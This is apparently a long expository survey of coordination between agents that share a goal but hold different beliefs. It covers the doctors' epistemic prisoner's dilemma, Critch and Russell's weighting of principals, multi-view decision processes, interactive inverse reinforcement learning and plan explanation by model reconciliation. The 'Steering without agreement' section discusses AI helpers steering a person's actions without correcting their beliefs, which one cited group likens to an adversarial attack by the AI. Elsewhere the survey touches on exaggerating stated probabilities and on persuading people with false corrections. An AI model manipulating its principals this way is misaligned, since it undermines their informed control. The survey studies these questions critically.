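| Her estimate of the chance that he is incompetent | Her probability of malaria after hearing him |
| --- | --- |
| 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 1% | 29% |

At 8 per cent or below, she drops under the two-thirds threshold and takes the bird flu medicine on her own judgement, not for the sake of cooperation. So a doctor who defects is claiming that she trusts her own tests and that there is a fair chance her colleague can't read his.

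In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, Hanson (2003) reaches a related conclusion about agents who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but lack the computing power. If their estimates pass certain simple consistency checks, they can knowingly disagree about a fact only if they also disagree about an average error, which doesn't depend on the state of the world. On this account, a record of the doctors' past diagnoses might address the source of their dispute, while more facts about the village would not.

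### When the weaker doctor should defer

Suppose they have such a record. She has been right 90 per cent of the time and he has been right 80 per cent, the two diseases are equally common, and their errors are independent. Deferring to her is only slightly better than splitting. They disagree in 26 per cent of cases, and she is right in 69 per cent of those, so following her yields about 10,400 useful units on average, while splitting yields 10,000. If he had been right 85 per cent of the time, she would be right in only 61 per cent of their disagreements, and splitting would be better. Deference is justified here only if the stronger doctor is right at least twice as often as the weaker one when they disagree.

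The weaker party may also know things that the stronger one doesn't. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, consider a doctor working with a statistical model trained on far more patients than the doctor has seen. The model is more accurate on average, but the doctor can see how a patient reacts to touch, which is hard to encode as data. A doctor who always deferred to the model would make no use of that information.

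Collina and colleagues instead have the two take turns stating a prediction and revising it. Each needs only to be calibrated, not perfectly Bayesian, meaning that outcomes it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. This must hold for each value of the other's latest prediction. Collina and colleagues prove that the two predictions then come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, on all but a fraction δ of days. If the two exchange only recommended actions, the limit is 1/(εδ). With ε and δ both 0.1, the limits are 1,000 and 100 rounds. On the days when they agree, their final predictions are also more accurate than either's first ones.

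I find this more useful than Aumann's theorem for partners of unequal ability, because a weak forecaster can meet the condition. A doctor who knows little can be perfectly calibrated by never sounding surer than the record warrants. Two doctors who keep repeating "99 per cent malaria" and "1 per cent malaria" cannot both be calibrated, because malaria would have to be the answer on 99 per cent of those days and also on 1 per cent of them. But the guarantee covers a long run of cases in which both parties learn the outcome each day, and House makes his offer only once. For a single case, Collina and colleagues go back to assuming two Bayesians who share a correct prior.

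### Not knowing that the goal is shared

The doctors know that they want the same thing. Richard Ngo argues in the discussion of *distributed vs centralized agents* that agents with the same utility function may not know that they share it. If neither is certain of the other's values, each would rather keep resources than hand them over, and they face the same dilemmas as agents with different goals.

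For example, suppose two agents each hold a tool that the other could use twice as well. They share a goal, but each has seen the other make one odd move and now puts the chance of a shared goal at 0.41, as the observer with a missing hypothesis did after one detour. A tool is worth nothing in the hands of an agent with a different goal. Each agent therefore values keeping its own tool and receiving the other's at 1 + 2 = 3, swapping at 0.82 + 2 = 2.82, both keeping their tools at 1 + 0.41 = 1.41, and giving without receiving at 0.82 + 0.41 = 1.23. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both keep their tools and achieve half of what they would have achieved by swapping.

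Wei Dai, whose comment prompted the exchange, thinks agents with the same values should coordinate easily because they have no reason to lie to each other. Ngo had given the example of citizens who all hate a dictator but can't act together. Dai answers that the citizens are mostly selfish and want others to take the risks, so they don't share values in the relevant sense. He says two AIs would share values in that sense if they had the same prior and the same utility function over states of the world.

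Ngo accepts the point about the citizens but keeps the argument about uncertainty, and I think he is right to. Proof of the other agent's goal would remove the uncertainty, but a common prior doesn't if it allows for partners with other goals. The argument also fails when the doubt is small, since each agent in the example would hand over its tool if it thought they were more than 50 per cent likely to share a goal.

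Dai's "and the same prior" matters because agents with the same goal but different priors can have a reason to lie. Say the doctors agree to average their stated probabilities of malaria and to buy only malaria medicine if the average exceeds 2/3. Her probability is 0.9 and his is 0.4. If both are honest, the average is 0.65 and they split the purchase, which gives 10,000 useful units. If she says 1.0, the average is 0.70 and they buy only malaria medicine, which she expects to give 13,500 useful units, so she has a reason to exaggerate for the patients' sake.

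### Cooperating anyway

MBlume proposes treating the case like an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and cooperating, since both doctors agree that 10,000 useful units are better than 5,000. Most readers who would defect in the ordinary game say they would defect here too. LessWrong's *Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), a short encyclopedia entry, also favors defecting unless the doctors adopt each other's beliefs or know that their choices are correlated.

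By the malaria doctor's figures, cooperating is worth it if her colleague is at least 49 percentage points more likely to cooperate when she does than when she doesn't. A correlation that strong is plausible for two doctors who have the same training and think alike but happened to examine different patients, because each can ask what she would have done with the other's evidence. It is much less plausible when the partners reason differently, because then one partner's choice is weak evidence of the other's.

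MBlume tests this by asking a commenter whether a young-earth creationist could be persuaded to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The commenter thinks so, because the creationist's bias needn't affect their reasoning about the game. But when the commenter imagines a game whose payoffs depend on the age of the earth, they answer "I don't know". A stronger partner similarly has to judge whether a weaker partner's weakness is limited to the subject in dispute or extends to the reasoning that would lead to cooperation.

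Binding promises would avoid the question. Another commenter notes that if both doctors can commit and prove it, they can simply agree to take 10,000 units each. Without such proof, both are tempted to cheat, and cheating seems more respectable than in the ordinary game, where a betrayed partner is angry. Here, either doctor who breaks the agreement expects House to vindicate the decision and the other doctor to be thankful.

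### Trading beliefs

In a variant called epistemic trade, each partner acts as if the other's beliefs were true. In House's game this leads to the same choices as cooperating, since the malaria doctor takes the bird flu medicine and her colleague takes the malaria medicine. They also make these choices if they average their beliefs, because at a 50 per cent chance of malaria, each doctor prefers 10,000 units of one medicine to 5,000 of the other.

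The main attraction of a trade is that the partners don't have to agree on a probability. Each only needs to know which action would be best if the other's beliefs were true. That is easy for two doctors choosing between two boxes, but a planner that looks two moves ahead can't work out which action follows from the beliefs of one that looks twenty moves ahead. A trade also treats the partners as equals, so if one doctor is right in 90 per cent of their disagreements, trading yields 3,500 fewer useful units on average than following her.

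Zollman warns that even if the two friends overcome their dilemma, they still face a bargaining problem, because they have to choose among the possible compromises and each would like one closer to her own belief.

### Giving weight to the better predictor

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, avoid fixing the compromise in advance. They consider two principals with different beliefs, and possibly different goals, who share one machine. They ask which policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal, by that principal's own beliefs, without being worse for the other. Any such policy chooses actions that maximise

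w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the principals' initial weights. P₁(observations) is the probability that the first principal's beliefs assigned to what the machine has since observed, and E₁[U₁] is her expected utility under her updated beliefs. So the machine evaluates each principal's interests using that principal's own beliefs, and it shifts weight towards whoever predicted the observations better.

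In their example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Each expects 27 from a bet that gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, so both prefer the bet to an even split, but only because they disagree about the colour. The bet always produces 30 in total, while the split produces 40.

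The doctors have no such rivalry, so the formula is simpler for them. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy is best for a single agent who believes that a weighted coin toss decided which principal's beliefs are true. If the principals share a utility function, that agent is simply unsure which of them to believe. With equal weights, a machine acting for both doctors gives malaria a 50 per cent probability and splits the medicines.

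The machine then gets a positive result from a blood test that is positive in 80 per cent of malaria outbreaks and 20 per cent of bird flu outbreaks. The malaria doctor's beliefs gave that result a probability of 0.794, and her colleague's gave it 0.206. These probabilities become the doctors' weights, so nobody had to decide beforehand which doctor was better. The machine's overall probability of malaria rises to 0.80, and it takes 15,000 units of malaria medicine.

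This is the best compromise when the partners differ in what they believe and new evidence arrives before they have to act. It doesn't help the planners in Wall of Fire, who share a world model and so predict every observation equally well, which means the weights never change. Critch and Russell also assume that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own in response. They call this assumption critical and leave the problem of how to reach that state to future work.

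### Machines built separately

Two hospitals could agree completely on what their machines should maximise and still build them separately, one on records from a malaria region and the other on records from bird flu outbreaks. If House made these machines his offer, they would get 5,000 useful units. The hospitals can agree on a welfare function without settling which prior each machine starts from, and several priors may be reasonable. The designers have to coordinate on the priors, just as players in Hi-Lo have to coordinate on High or Low.

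They could avoid the problem by building one machine, but they may want two so that a single fault can't disable both, or so that neither hospital controls everything. If they build two, they could agree on a rule that computes one shared probability from the evidence both machines have. The machines would then not have to report their own probabilities, so neither could exaggerate them. But the weaker machine must be able to compute the rule, and the rule leaves out evidence that only one machine has.

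## A helper whose partner has a wrong picture of the world

*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies the case where one agent has the correct world model and knows what its partner wrongly believes. Its example is a self-driving car whose owner can take the wheel. They share the goal of a fast, safe trip, but the owner gives too much weight to rare accidents, so she may take over when the car is driving well. The car looks for a way of driving that turns out well given how she will react to it, without trying to change her beliefs.

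### One reward and two models

A multi-view decision process has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a reward ρ(s) between 0 and 1 for each state s. At each step, the agents see the state, act at the same moment and receive the same reward. The utility of a whole history is

U = ρ(s₁) + γρ(s₂) + γ²ρ(s₃) + …,

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each agent also has its own transition model. When the pair takes the joint action a in state s, the two agents give the next state s′ the probabilities μ₁(s′ | s, a) and μ₂(s′ | s, a). Like the couriers, they value every outcome alike but expect different utilities from the same plans.

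The first agent, the helper, has the correct model μ₁. It commits to a policy, a rule (possibly random) for choosing an action in each state. The partner learns the policy and plays the best response according to its own model, μ₂. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Few people plan so exactly, but Dimitrakakis and colleagues use the best response to represent how a person behaves after getting used to the helper.

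Suppose a robot and a gardener both want a seedling to survive. The robot can feed it and the gardener can water it. Watering adds 2/3 to its chance of survival and feeding adds 1/3. But the gardener wrongly believes that plant food and water together burn the roots, so that a fed seedling survives only if it stays dry. The table gives the true chance of survival and, in brackets, what the gardener believes it to be:

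| | Gardener waters | Gardener leaves it dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Robot feeds** | 1 (0) | 1/3 (1/3) |
| **Robot doesn't feed** | 2/3 (1/3) | 0 (0) |

The best joint plan is to feed and water, which gives the seedling a survival probability of 1. A naive robot assumes that the gardener shares its model, so it commits to feeding and expects him to water. He doesn't, and the seedling's survival probability is 1/3. If the robot commits to not feeding, he waters and the probability is 2/3. The robot can do better still by committing to feed with a probability just under ½, provided the gardener must decide before he knows whether it has fed. Watering still looks slightly better to him then, so he waters, and the seedling survives with a probability just under 5/6.

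Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that the three values always come in this order:

joint optimum ≥ best commitment ≥ naive plan.

No commitment can beat the joint optimum, which is the best of all pairs of plans. The best commitment is at least as good as the naive plan, because the helper can commit to the naive plan.

A robot that made no commitment could not get above 1/3. Feeding the seedling helps no matter what the gardener does, so he would expect the robot to feed it in the end and would not water it.

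### Any conflict can come from beliefs alone

The payoffs in the seedling example come from a standard example in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012), each divided by three. In the original, the players want different things. The seedling version keeps those incentives, but the players share a goal and one of them is wrong about roots.

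This translation is always possible. Dimitrakakis and colleagues show in Lemma 1 that any two-player general-sum stochastic game can be turned into a multi-view decision process in polynomial time and space, so the translated game does not become unmanageably large. A stochastic game moves from state to state as the players act, and "general-sum" means that their payoffs can be related in any way.

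The translation is easy to construct for a game with a single move. We scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, then add a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. If a pair of actions gave the first player 0.7 and the second 0.2, the first player now believes those actions lead to the good state with probability 0.7, and the second believes the probability is 0.2. Each player expects the same payoff as before, so the incentives are unchanged. In longer games, we give each move a small chance of ending play in the good or the bad state. The players agree on that chance and on how play continues otherwise, and disagree only about how likely each ending is.

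Even a game of pure conflict can be recast as one in which the players share a goal but hold different beliefs. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose instead that both players want a lamp to light, but one is certain that matching sides will light it and the other is certain that different sides will. They will still try to outguess each other, and each will think that the other is trying to keep the lamp dark.

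So a common goal does not by itself rule out any kind of conflict. The doctors' dilemma is one example, and an engineer who gives two machines the same reward function has not ruled out any other textbook game either. But evidence can settle a conflict of belief, unlike a conflict of interest. If two people want a lamp lit but disagree about how to light it, they can look at the lamp, and after a few rounds at least one of them should change their mind. The loser at ordinary matching pennies has no such mistake to discover. The lemma leaves this difference out because, in a multi-view process, neither agent's model ever changes, however much the agents see.

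### What the naive helper can lose

The lemma allows the models to be as different as the conflict requires. If they are nearly the same, a helper that ignores the difference should lose little. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that the naive plan is worth at least

joint optimum − 2γD / (1 − γ)².

Here D is the largest gap between the two models in any state and for any joint action. The gap is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the models assign to each next state. D is 0 if the models agree and 2 if they never allow the same outcome.

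The factor of 2 arises because the two models can differ on both the pair of plans the helper hoped for and the actual pair. Suppose the values they assign to any pair of plans differ by at most e. Under the partner's model, the partner's reply is at least as good as the one the helper hoped for. Under the helper's model, the hoped-for pair may be worth up to e more than under the partner's, and the actual pair up to e less. The helper therefore loses at most 2e.

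The simulations in the paper use γ = 0.95. The factor in front of D is then 1.9/0.0025 = 760, while the total reward can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below 20/760, or about 0.026, which means that the models' probabilities for where any action leads can differ by at most 1.3 percentage points. If a driver thinks the chance of an accident at each step is 2.5 per cent when it is really 0.1 per cent, D is 0.048 and the bound allows a loss of 36, which is more than the maximum total reward of 20.

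One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how many chances there are for the models' disagreement to matter, and the other reflects how much reward can be lost each time, so the bound is tighter for short tasks. With γ = 0.5, the total reward is at most 2, and the bound is informative as long as the models differ by less than 25 percentage points. Dimitrakakis and colleagues also give a version that depends on how far the partner's reply differs from the intended one and on how much the partner's actions affect what happens, so a partner with no influence can do no harm, whatever it believes. But this version contains the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)².

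They also give a condition under which knowing the partner's model guarantees an improvement. The helper takes the partner's reply to the naive plan as fixed and shifts towards its own best response to that reply, but not so far that the partner would switch. This doesn't help in the garden, where the gardener replies to the naive plan by leaving the seedling dry. The robot's best response to that is to feed, which it already does. The gain from 1/3 to 5/6 comes entirely from changing the gardener's reply, which the condition doesn't cover.

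*Multi-View Decision Processes* was accepted at NIPS 2017, and in the published reviews one referee found it hard to tell whether its bounds "say anything non-trivial". At the discount used in the simulations, the bounds are non-trivial only for partners whose models are almost correct.

### Finding the best commitment

Dimitrakakis and colleagues' algorithm looks for a good commitment by working backwards from the last step of the task. For each state, it keeps the value the helper expects from there on under the correct model and the value the partner expects under its own. At each earlier step, it goes through the partner's actions and, for each one, looks for the helper's best mixture of actions that would make the partner choose it. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The algorithm then keeps the best result, updates both values and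 moves back a step.

The garden example has only one step. If the robot feeds the seedling with probability q, the gardener believes its chance of survival is (1 − q)/3 if he waters it and q/3 if he leaves it dry, so he waters only if q is at most ½. When he waters, the true chance of survival is 2/3 + q/3, which reaches its maximum of 5/6 at q = ½. (At exactly ½ he is indifferent, so in practice the robot would stay just below.) The best way to get him to leave the seedling dry is to feed it for certain, but its chance of survival is then only 1/3, so the algorithm chooses to feed with probability ½ and have him water.

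When there is more than one step, the algorithm only approximates the best commitment. It picks the best mixture for a late state as if play had started there. But the partner knows the helper's later plans when it makes its earlier choices, so the helper may gain by promising something that will not be best when the time comes. For instance, the robot might promise to feed next month only if the gardener waters this month. Dimitrakakis and colleagues give a counterexample in which the best policy depends on which states the agents have already visited.

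Computing the exact answer is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the task grows. This follows from Lemma 1, because Letchford and colleagues proved that finding the best commitment in a general-sum stochastic game is NP-hard. One of their proofs uses the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In the matching game, the leader can make one threat for each item. The threat induces the follower to hand over the item's value, but it also lowers what the follower expects from the game by the item's weight. If the total weight passes the limit, the follower declines to play, so choosing the best threats is as hard as solving the knapsack problem. When the players share a goal but not a model, the threats become promises to do things that the partner believes would harm that goal.

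If both models were the same, this difficulty would disappear and the pair could plan as quickly as a single agent. A NIPS referee doubted that backward induction could work here, because positions in general-sum games often have several equilibria with different values. Commitment removes part of that problem, since the partner only has to reply to a fixed plan. But there is still no guarantee of how close the algorithm comes to the best commitment.

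### A driver who fears the fast lane

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulations in which a program plays the person. The helper acts by default, and the person can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. In the first simulation, the helper and the person share a car on a highway where faster lanes carry a higher risk of an accident. The person overestimates that risk and wants to drive in a slower lane than is best. In the second, they must find food on a five-by-five grid while maintaining a shelter that may collapse. The person overestimates the relevant probabilities and thinks that diagonal moves go wrong more often than they do.

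One version of the algorithm could randomise, one could not, and a third used a single rule throughout. Dimitrakakis and colleagues compared them with a naive helper, which planned with the correct model and assumed that the person did too. They also ran one pair in which both agents used the person's mistaken model and another in which both used the correct one.

All three versions did considerably better than the naive helper and the mistaken pair, and the version that could randomise did slightly better than the other two. As the person's error shrank, scores approached those of the pair with two correct models. Raising the penalty for overriding the helper had the same effect on all but the mistaken pair, because a person who disagrees with the helper is then less likely to intervene.

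When overriding carried only a small penalty, the naive helper did worse than the mistaken pair. To see why, suppose a trip is worth 10 in the fast lane, 8 in the middle lane and 6 in the slow lane. The driver is right about the slow lane but thinks the middle lane is worth 5.5 and the fast lane 2.

| The car's plan | Overriding costs 1 | Overriding costs 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume she shares its model | 5 | 10 |
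| Follow her mistaken plan | 6 | 6 |
| Commit to the best plan given her beliefs | 8 | 10 |

If overriding carries a penalty of 1, the naive car picks the fast lane and she steers it into the slow one, because 6 − 1 is more than the 2 she expects from staying. A car that followed her plan would have reached the same lane without the penalty. The middle lane does better than either, because she dislikes it but not quite enough to override. If the penalty is 5, she puts up with the fast lane.

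Giving the car a better model can therefore make the pair worse off, as greater search depth did in Wall of Fire. Radanovic's research group makes this point in the Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research Spotlight*. Improving one agent's accuracy can lower the joint result unless that agent also allows for the other's errors.

### How well the helper must know its partner

In these simulations, the helper knew the person's model exactly. An earlier preprint, *Multi-view Sequential Games* by Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues (2017), reports that a helper can be useful even if its beliefs about the person's model are inaccurate. That makes sense in the highway example, where the middle lane is still the best choice as long as she values it at more than 5 and the fast lane at less than 5.

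*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) describes experiments in which real people worked with an AI system on grid-based tasks. The people and the system did better together when the system's design took account of what people believe about its intentions. Those beliefs are about the helper, not the world, but they also determine how a person responds to the helper's plan. The method relies on past data and assumes that people's beliefs stay stable.

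If the partner's behaviour keeps changing, the helper has to keep revising its commitment. In *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019) study a helper that commits to a new policy in each of T rounds and sees the partner's policy for that round only afterwards. They measure the helper's regret, which is how much more reward it would have received with the best single policy in hindsight. If the partner's policy changes by no more than about T^(−α) from one round to the next, total regret grows no faster than T raised to the larger of 1 − 3α/7 and 1/4. With α = 1, a hundred times as many rounds would cut the guaranteed average regret about sevenfold. With α = 0, which allows abrupt changes, they show that a similar guarantee would require solving a problem that researchers believe to be intractable. Low regret ensures a good joint result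 only in games where the helper can choose a policy that limits the damage from a poor partner.

### When the helper doesn't know the goal

So far the helper has known the shared reward. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the helper has the right model of the world, but only its partner knows the reward. At the start of each round, the helper commits to a policy. The partner responds, and the helper infers the reward from that response.

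In their main test, the two agents control a cart on a seven-by-seven grid with three hidden rewards. The partner knows where they are and steers. The helper can open two doors at a time, so choosing a policy amounts to building a maze for the partner. A route through one maze reveals only part of what the partner wants, because the helper can't tell whether the partner avoided a square or couldn't reach it easily. Watching the partner in new mazes improved the helper's estimates much more than watching further trips through the same maze.

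Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that a helper can identify its partner's reward, apart from its scale and zero point, from the partner's response to one well-chosen commitment. The proof assumes that the partner responds perfectly and that the helper can create any environment it likes. The result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the helper already knows how its partner turns goals into actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reverses the order of moves, so that the robot sees the person's action before it acts. What the robot can infer from that action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

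With a perfect partner, the helper does best by committing to its own part of the joint optimum. This is no longer true when the partner is noisily rational. Suppose the partner can walk to a box containing 3 coins or to a cupboard that contains 1 coin if the helper unlocks it. With β = 1, a partner who expects the cupboard to be unlocked goes to the box 88 per cent of the time, and the pair gets 2.76 coins on average. If the helper commits to keeping the cupboard locked, the partner goes to the box 95 per cent of the time and the average rises to 2.86. The helper should therefore make this commitment, even though unlocking the cupboard would be better if the partner went there anyway.

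The helper may have no commitment that is best from every position. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that this can happen with any partner who is more likely to choose an action the higher its value. It can also happen with a partner who usually plays perfectly but sometimes acts at random. The usual planning methods depend on such a commitment existing, so they can settle on an inferior one when it doesn't. In the experiments, approximate methods that keep one value for each agent still beat the joint-optimum plan, and by more when the partner was noisier.

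A partner that occasionally slips but plans as if it never will has, in effect, a wrong world model, because it misjudges what its own decisions will lead to. The helper then has the same problem as the car with the fearful driver, even though the partner is right about everything else.

### Steering without agreement

In all these cases, the helper gets a better result by changing what its partner does without changing what the partner believes. This could be called manipulation rather than coordination. Radanovic's group accepts that comparison for a stronger kind of steering, in which the helper reshapes the environment so that some of the partner's actions become less rewarding or seem to have different effects. They write in the Saarland Informatics Campus article that, in machine-learning terms, this is an adversarial attack by the AI on the person.

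The natural reply is that the partner gains by its own standards, because both agents want the same result. Commitment is also more open than an attack, because the gardener knows the odds that the robot will feed the seedling and freely chooses what looks best to him. If he later learned the truth about roots, he would be glad of the outcome.

That reply assumes that the helper is right. If the gardener were right about the roots, the same coin toss would halve the seedling's chance, from the 1/3 available without feeding to 1/6. The gardener believes he is right, so as he sees it, the robot has announced that it will ruin half the seedlings he waters, and he has reason to doubt that it shares his goal. The formal analysis assumes that the agent that commits has the correct model, so it doesn't settle who should commit when both agents claim to be right, as two doctors with opposite diagnoses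 would.

The way a helper steers its partner also affects whether the partner corrects his mistake. If the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to feed each seedling, about half the seedlings the gardener waters will also have been fed, and all of those live. He would soon stop believing in burnt roots, and the pair could move to the joint optimum. A robot that never feeds would get 2/3 from him every season, but he would never see a seedling that had both food and water. Similarly, if the car stays in the middle lane, its driver never finds out that the fast lane is safer than she thinks, so the car has to keep avoiding it. In these last two cases, each season or trip goes better than it would with a naive helper, but the partner learns nothing that would make the best plan acceptable.

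## A robot that explains a plan which looks wrong

The robot in the garden could also tell the gardener the truth, that plant food and water do no harm together. He would then water a seedling that the robot has fed, and it would survive for certain instead of with a probability just under 5/6. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives an algorithm for this kind of explanation. When a robot's plan looks wasteful to a person watching it, the robot works out which of her beliefs to correct so that the plan makes sense to her.

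### An explanation as a set of corrections

A planning model lists what is true at the start, what the goal is and, for each action, its cost, the conditions it requires and its effects. The robot plans with its own model, M_R. The observer judges the plan with M_H, which is her picture of the robot's model. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. A plan needs explaining when

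C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R) but C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H).

In other words, the plan is the best one by the robot's model, but the observer can think of a cheaper one. A complete explanation is a set of corrections E that removes the gap:

C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E).

Chakraborti and colleagues call this process "model reconciliation." Each correction has to agree with the robot's own model. Otherwise, they point out, the robot could persuade the observer with corrections it knows to be false.

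Their example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to carry a block from one place to another. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so one action does both. The observer knows none of this. She thinks the robot can simply drive off, and that tucking the arm affects only the arm. If every action costs 1, a single correction is enough:

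| | Before the correction | After "moving requires a tucked arm" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Best plan in the observer's model** | pick up, move, put down (cost 3) | pick up, tuck, move, put down (cost 4) |
| **Robot's plan in the observer's model** | pick up, tuck, move, put down (cost 4) | pick up, tuck, move, put down (cost 4) |

The robot's plan has the same cost in both columns. It looked wasteful because the observer thought a lower-cost plan would work, but that plan would have tipped the robot over.

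### How much to tell

The observer in this example has three gaps in her model, and the robot mentions only one of them. Chakraborti and colleagues compare four kinds of explanation:

| Kind of explanation | What Fetch would tell the observer |
| --- | --- |
| Every difference (model patch) | Moving requires a tucked arm. Moving requires a lowered torso. Tucking also lowers the torso. |
| Differences in the plan's own actions (plan patch) | The same three facts |
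| Smallest sufficient set (minimally complete) | Moving requires a tucked arm. |
| Smallest set that later corrections cannot undo (minimally monotonic) | Moving requires a lowered torso. Tucking also lowers the torso. |

Telling the observer everything always works, but the list may be long. A plan patch is usually shorter, although here it is no shorter because both actions with missing details are in the plan. A plan patch can also fail, because the observer may prefer another plan that relies on a false belief about an action the robot never takes.

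The smallest sufficient set has a different weakness, which is that a fact the observer learns later can make the plan look wrong again. For example, she might accept that moving requires a tucked arm and later learn that it also requires a lowered torso. She still doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so she now expects the robot to tuck and then crouch, and she thinks its four-step plan can't work. The two facts in the bottom row prevent this because they make the plan optimal in her model, and it stays optimal if she later learns that the arm must be tucked.

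To find the smallest sufficient set, the algorithm starts from the observer's model and tries adding single corrections, then pairs, then threes, until it reaches a model in which the robot's plan is optimal. To find the set that later corrections can't undo, it starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest group of facts the robot can withhold such that the plan remains optimal whichever of them the observer learns later. The robot must tell her the rest. If withholding a group of facts makes the plan suboptimal, the algorithm can skip every larger group that contains it.

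Both searches slow down quickly as the number of differences grows, because ten differences allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 mixtures of the two models and testing each mixture means solving a planning problem. In one block-stacking problem, finding the smallest sufficient set took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. In the block-stacking tests, two or three corrections out of ten were enough to explain the plan, and three to five kept the explanation valid after later corrections. In a delivery domain with five differences, the observer needed at least four corrections.

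### Paying to avoid an explanation

Instead of explaining its best plan, the robot can choose an explicable one, meaning a plan that the observer would expect from a sensible robot given her own model. That may cost more, and it isn't always possible. If she expects the robot to use a corridor that has collapsed, it can't do what she expects. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the robot mix the two approaches. It looks for a plan π and a set of corrections E that minimise

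|E| + α × (C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R)),

on condition that π is optimal in the observer's corrected model. |E| is the number of corrections, and the bracket is the extra cost of π compared with the robot's best plan. A high α makes extra cost matter more, so the robot explains more. A low α suits a rover on Mars, which can send little data and does better to behave as expected.

A follow-up by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, gives typical figures for a simulated robot in a damaged building. The robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. In-between plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction, while plans that needed none cost 16. These averages come from different sets of trials, but treating them as three options for one task shows how α decides between them:

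| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best plan, 2.5 corrections | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |
| In-between plan, 1 correction | 1.3 | **1.9** | 4.0 |
| Explicable plan, no corrections | **1.05** | 3.15 | 10.5 |

The formula covers a single task, which favours the explicable plan. An observer who has heard a correction may remember it next time, but a robot following the explicable plan has to take the longer route on every trip. At α = 0.1, the total penalty for three identical trips would rise to 3.15 with the explicable plan but stay at 2.5 with the full explanation. A robot that always does what its partner expects also leaves her mistake uncorrected, as the car did by staying in the middle lane.

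In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book on this line of research, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) add a third option of leaving the observer somewhat puzzled and counting that as a penalty. In their example, a commander outside a building wrongly believes that a passage near the robot's goal is open and that one near its starting point is blocked. The robot can correct both beliefs and take the quick route, or it can say only that the passage near the goal is blocked and clear some rubble from another path. It can also clear the rubble and say nothing, even though the commander will think this a poor plan. If the penalty for each correction is as high as 50 units, saying nothing is the best choice.

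The robot's actions can also replace an explanation. If the commander sees the robot come through a corridor she thought was blocked, she can correct her map. In the 2018 follow-up, some people asked to write explanations left such facts out because the plan's success would reveal them.

### What people made of the explanations

Chakraborti and colleagues ran two studies for that follow-up. In the first, participants played the robot. Each saw 12 routes through a building, together with a teammate's outdated map, and marked the changes that would convince the teammate that the route was correct and the best available. The 12 participants who received only this instruction mostly marked every difference. Another 10, who were also told to use as little information as possible, mostly marked the smallest sufficient set. So people can find the smallest sufficient set, at least on small maps,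 but they don't look for it by default.

In the second study, 27 participants played the commander. On each of 12 maps, they judged whether the robot's route was the best or merely a workable one. A right answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. Asking for an explanation lost 5 points, and skipping a map didn't change the score. Each explanation was one of three kinds, chosen at random, and gave either every difference, only those related to the plan, or the smallest sufficient set.

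Participants who asked for an explanation mostly judged the route correctly. Their answers after a complete explanation are weak evidence on their own, because the right answer was always "the best" and a participant who simply trusted the robot would have given it. But on five maps, the plan patch showed only that the route would work, and most participants noticed the difference. A majority also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The study had no comparison group that judged the same routes without access to explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations improved people's judgment.

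Participants also asked for an explanation in about a third of the cases where the route was already the best one on their own map, although under the theory such a route needs no explanation. With this scoring, asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a right answer by about seven percentage points, so the requests may reflect only mild doubt. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute them partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of checking a route, since people are not perfect planners.

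### One correction at a time

Even a short list of corrections may be hard to absorb all at once. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that spreads its corrections over the course of the plan. The robot finds the first action where its plan differs from the one the observer expects. Just before that action, it gives her the corrections she needs to expect it, then looks for the next difference. A later correction might make an earlier action look wrong again, so one version of the method searches back from the robot's model to rule this out. Another version ignores past actions, on the assumption that a busy observer won't reconsider them.

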